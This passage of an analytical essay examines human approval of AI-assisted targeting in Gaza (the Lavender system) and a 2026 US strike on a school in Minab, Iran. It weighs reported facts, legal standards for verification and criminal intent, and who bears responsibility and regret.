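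This flexibility is reasonable, since nineteen minutes would be too long for air defence and may be too short for an apartment block. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators select the targets, so it applies to some approvers whom the UN definition leaves out. But the Lieber Institute's article warns that the standard could become a formality, and recommends minimum review procedures, clearer explanations of systems' outputs and stricter requirements for high-risk functions. Without a minimum, a commander who allows eight seconds for each building can maintain that this is appropriate, and his officer cannot cite a figure in the directive to contradict him.

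## Gaza and Minab, two cases of approved targets

The duty officer is invented, but journalists have described real approvals that resemble hers. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly accepted lists of people a program had marked as militants. In Iran, the United States destroyed a school during a bombing campaign that relied heavily on AI, though it is unclear whether AI helped choose the school. Most of the evidence about both cases comes from unnamed officials.

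### The officers' account of Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* described a system that the Israeli army had used to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza, and their homes, for possible air strikes. It marked them as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, whom he identified only by an initial. They told him that:

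- Early in the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people on Lavender's lists and found that it was right about 90 per cent of them. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the program had chosen someone.
- One officer usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.
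- The army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one low-ranking militant.

If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The number of wrongful deaths could be lower or higher, because it is unclear how many of the 37,000 people on the list the army attacked, and a strike on a home could also kill people who were never on it. The officer's check could catch a mistake only if Lavender had marked a woman.

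The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm case by case.

Both accounts could be partly true, since officers may not have carried out the independent check that the rule requires. But the testimony of six officers can't establish how typical their experience was. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared their testimony with the Guardian, so a second outlet considered it credible enough to publish.

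Later testimony describes how such mistakes happen, but not how common they are. In February 2025, the Associated Press quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who had found that the only evidence against several people was a spreadsheet attached to their profiles. The spreadsheet was titled "finals" in Arabic and listed at least 1,000 high-school students who were due to sit an exam. He caught the mistake because he opened the file and could read it, but an officer who only checked that the target was male would have missed it.

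### The strike on the school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, cites a teacher who was in the yard with her preschoolers when the first missile struck, at about 11:16. The second followed less than a minute later. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, but many parents said they had half an hour or less to collect their children.

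Airwars says that at least 157 people died and that it has identified 123 dead children, all aged 13 or younger. The same assessment also gives a minimum of 152, which excludes deaths Airwars could not confirm independently of the Iranian authorities. The prosecutor in Minab announced a final count of 156, down from an earlier official figure of 168. The 156 were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a six-month-old fetus. Iranian state media have reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The lower totals are based on named individuals and are probably more accurate.

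The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school had its own website. By 2018, satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times report. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its database entry, and the analyst's note never reached the commanders.

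The commanders may have had a more general warning. In July 2026, Cohen reported for CNN that senior commanders had bypassed alerts that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

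Few people remained whose main job was to prevent such mistakes. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut by 90 per cent the teams that help commanders avoid civilian deaths, according to Michigan Public (2026). These teams had helped draw up lists of places not to strike, including schools. At Central Command, which ran the campaign, the team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the Minab site, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

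President Trump first said that Iran had bombed the school, but an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Within two weeks, a preliminary inquiry had pointed to an American missile. An officer from outside Central Command submitted his findings in April, and Central Command kept them. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers would hold back the nearly finished report until at least after the 3 November elections. In early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had published it.

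### Whether AI chose the school

The whole campaign depended on Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, where staff can plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. It can also suggest targets, rank them and match them with weapons. Claude, Anthropic's language model, scans and summarises documents within Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its most important targets in Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, although planners had prepared many of them long before.

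None of this shows that AI proposed the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the compound had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades. Its sources, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, say that the US mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets rather than fixed ones like this. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the strike.

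A separate question is whether AI moved the site up the list for the first day. The Decoder says Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. The New York Times (2026) says Claude doesn't directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The two reports disagree about what Claude does, and neither says it picked out the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon about this in March.

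AI may also have contributed because people trusted it to notice mistakes. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it didn't. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but his article lists people's overreliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and the staff cuts. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. It has since enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag mistakes that people missed.

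The reports therefore conflict less than their headlines do. People could have put the school on the list and failed to correct the entry, while others assumed that the software would catch the problem. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a comparison of old and new images could have revealed the school. That is a good argument for using software as a second check, but it doesn't show that anyone had set up Maven to do this.

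*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, since deaths also depend on how many strikes a force carries out and where. But a program that makes each strike slightly more accurate could still lead to more deaths if it allows many more strikes.

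### "A human makes the final decision"

In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He said that Anthropic doesn't know exactly how the military used its models, but that the use had not violated the company's policies, because he thought the military had obeyed its principle that "a human makes the final decision".

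If he is right, no program launched the missiles by itself, so at least one person could have refused, and investigators have someone to question. Anthropic held the principle before the strike. Earlier in the year, Amodei had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

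Amodei could know that people approve American strikes without knowing how the military used Claude, just as someone can know that a judge signs every search warrant without knowing what she read before signing a particular one. The Next Web therefore goes too far when it objects that he can't know the military obeyed the principle if he doesn't know how it used Claude. His evidence would be about the military's usual procedure, which is probably why he said "I think".

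Other critics accept that a person approved the strike but doubt that the approval achieved much. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, warns that targeting could become so fast that human decisions amount to a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, fears that integrating Claude into Maven could dilute human judgment. He points out that a force with a thousand targets may still not have the right ones.

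A defender can answer that the principle covers only who may decide, not how well they decide. A supplier can't inspect classified target files, and checking them is the military's job. Shanahan himself told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. This division of labour is reasonable, provided the supplier doesn't cite the principle as evidence that the military checked the files.

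The unhurried, rushed and unlucky officers all made the final decision, so Amodei's statement doesn't establish which of them the approver at Minab resembled. It also doesn't establish whether Claude summarised or ranked anything about this site. If Claude had played no part, the principle would still have been followed and the children would still have died, which suggests that a company or army that wants to prevent such deaths needs a stricter principle.

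### The law for those who approve

Additional Protocol I requires anyone whose approval launches an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers this rule customary law, which binds every state. Since 2023, the Pentagon has instructed commanders in its manual to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military target.

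What is feasible depends on the target. The naval compound in Minab had stood in the same place for years and the United States chose when to attack, so looking at a recent photograph seems to have been feasible. A defender of the planners could reply that they needed surprise and had 1,000 targets to prepare, but the planners had also decided how many targets to strike on the first day.

Even when the target has been verified, an attack is unlawful if commanders expect it to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. They have to weigh the two for each attack, which is hard to reconcile with a standing allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any low-ranking militant. The Israeli military says it assesses each case individually. If it does, that answers the objection in principle, though the assessments could still be wrong.

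An approver who fails in these duties breaks the law but doesn't necessarily commit a war crime, because a crime also requires a guilty state of mind, known as the mental element. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a person commits the crime of attacking civilians only if they attack them intentionally. An approver who sincerely believes that a school is a naval building doesn't intend to attack a school, even if she was careless in forming that belief.

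Other courts have set a lower standard. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The trial judges held that recklessness could be enough for guilt but negligence could not. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk he should have noticed.

Minab may fall close to that line. In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed "the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack" (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The findings concern strikes on the school and on a sports centre in Lamerd, which together killed at least 178 civilians (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). According to Crust News, the mission thought that leaving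 the target database out of date "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the mission's report as lacking credibility.

According to Anzalone, the mission concluded that the US had intentionally targeted the school building. That rules out a missile aimed at the base next door that went astray, but it doesn't mean that anyone knew the building was a school. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and a finding about a country doesn't identify a guilty person. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew that their intelligence was old and struck anyway, which sounds more like recklessness than negligence. But the content of the alerts matters, because the commanders would have learned much less from a general notice on thousands of entries than from a warning about this site.

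Under the Rome Statute's rule of command responsibility, a commander can also be guilty of crimes his subordinates commit if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Because the rule requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, it may not cover a commander who gives his officers 20 seconds for each target. If an officer made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for her commander to answer for, and software can't be the guilty subordinate. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander's own orders were criminal and that he had the necessary state of mind.

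Penalties less severe than criminal punishment require less proof. In 2015, an American aircraft destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but charged nobody with a crime, on the ground that they had not known it was a hospital. A state must also make reparation for its forces' violations even if no court convicts anyone.

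### What the approvers decided and what they knew

If the Gaza officers' account is right, they ratified targets with unusually little judgment of their own. +972 Magazine reports that staff treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision". An officer who would have rejected a woman but approved an innocent man was judging only the target's sex. The broader judgment belonged to whoever decided, after the sample was checked, that a list with one mistake in ten was good enough to bomb from.

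At Minab, the approver probably approved a target based on an old human judgment, which can be just as hard to question as an AI's recommendation. The staff who had classified the compound years earlier might have moved on, and the database entry recorded no doubts. An approver who accepts such an entry because it is in the official database is in much the same position as someone who accepts an AI's score of 87.

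The officers in Gaza could not know which of Lavender's targets were mistaken, but if they knew about the sample, they knew that some were. Like the rushed officer, they may have an excuse for missing a particular innocent man, but not for accepting the arrangement. Objecting may have been difficult for a junior officer during a war. The officers' commanders had less of an excuse, because they had the results of the sample and could have ordered longer reviews.

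For Minab, the answer depends on facts that the Pentagon hasn't released. A commander who overrode a warning about the site would resemble the unhurried officer, since he could have asked for a newer photograph. Suppose instead that senior commanders had bypassed the alerts and a more junior approver saw a file with no warnings. She would be closer to the rushed officer if she had no time to look further. She would be closer to the unlucky officer only if she had made every reasonable check, and the school was not hard to find, since it had a website.

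### Who should answer, and who should regret

Others besides the person who approved the strike on the school are answerable for it, including the commanders who set the pace and the staff who reviewed the building without correcting its entry. The defence secretary is also answerable, because he cut the teams that might have objected. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note did at least record what he or she saw, but whether that was enough depends on whether analysts knew that the tool didn't feed into the target database. Palantir's part is in dispute, and Anthropic is answerable only if Claude contributed to the strike.

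An inquiry could stop too early by blaming only the last person to approve the target, which would put her in a moral crumple zone, or by blaming the AI, which would spare everyone because a program can't answer to the families. In Gaza, the difficulty comes earlier, because the Israeli military denies using the kind of system its officers described. It therefore won't tell a relative why a program chose a particular man.

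American leaders have so far given the families in Minab very little. In June, according to Crust News, Trump said that "mistakes are made" and that nobody did it on purpose. In July he told Fox News that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. These remarks express something like a bystander's regret, although he was commander-in-chief of the forces that fired the missiles.

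Amodei's phrase, "a really terrible thing to happen", also expresses regret about an event rather than an act, though one phrase from an interview can't show what he feels. Regret about the event fits what he says he knows. If he learned that Claude had ranked the school as a target, he could fittingly regret his company's part in its destruction, much like the engineer whose software listed the duty officer's building.

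Agent-regret clearly fits whoever approved the strike on the school. It also fits those who fired the missiles, because they took part, even if they knew only the target's coordinates. Reviewers who looked at the site and left its entry unchanged can think "I let this happen".

Agent-regret is also appropriate for the officers in Gaza, for every innocent person whose bombing they authorised, but most of them may never learn who those people were. The software may also have weakened the feeling. The Guardian quoted one officer, who had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, as saying that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier. He may have meant that the program had no desire for revenge, which would be an advantage, but he or a colleague still authorised the bombing.

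### Whether anyone was in control

The American system failed the tracking condition at Minab, whatever part AI played. Its files contained a note that the site had changed, but the note could not reach anyone deciding whether to bomb it. Whether the system met the tracing condition is less clear. If some staff counted on Maven to catch outdated intelligence, while Palantir regarded that as the military's job, each relied on the other for a check that neither made. A senior commander may still have understood both the software and the state of the data.

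Other checks might have caught the mistake. The Decoder describes target vetting, an optional process that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Albergotti reports that human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the last day or two before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images of the site. Nobody has established whether they did. Without the old images, they had little reason to become suspicious.

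In Gaza, the officers' approvals added almost no control if they consisted of a 20-second check on the target's sex. Their commanders had some control, since they decided what error rate and how many civilian deaths to accept. The system may have tracked the commanders' wishes closely, but on this account it didn't track whether a particular man was a militant, which the law required someone to verify. If analysts examined each target independently, as the military says, the approvals could have been real judgments. Records of how long reviewers had each file open and how often they rejected a target would help settle which account is right.

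For Minab, the unpublished report may already say who approved the school, what their screen showed and whether they overrode a warning about it.
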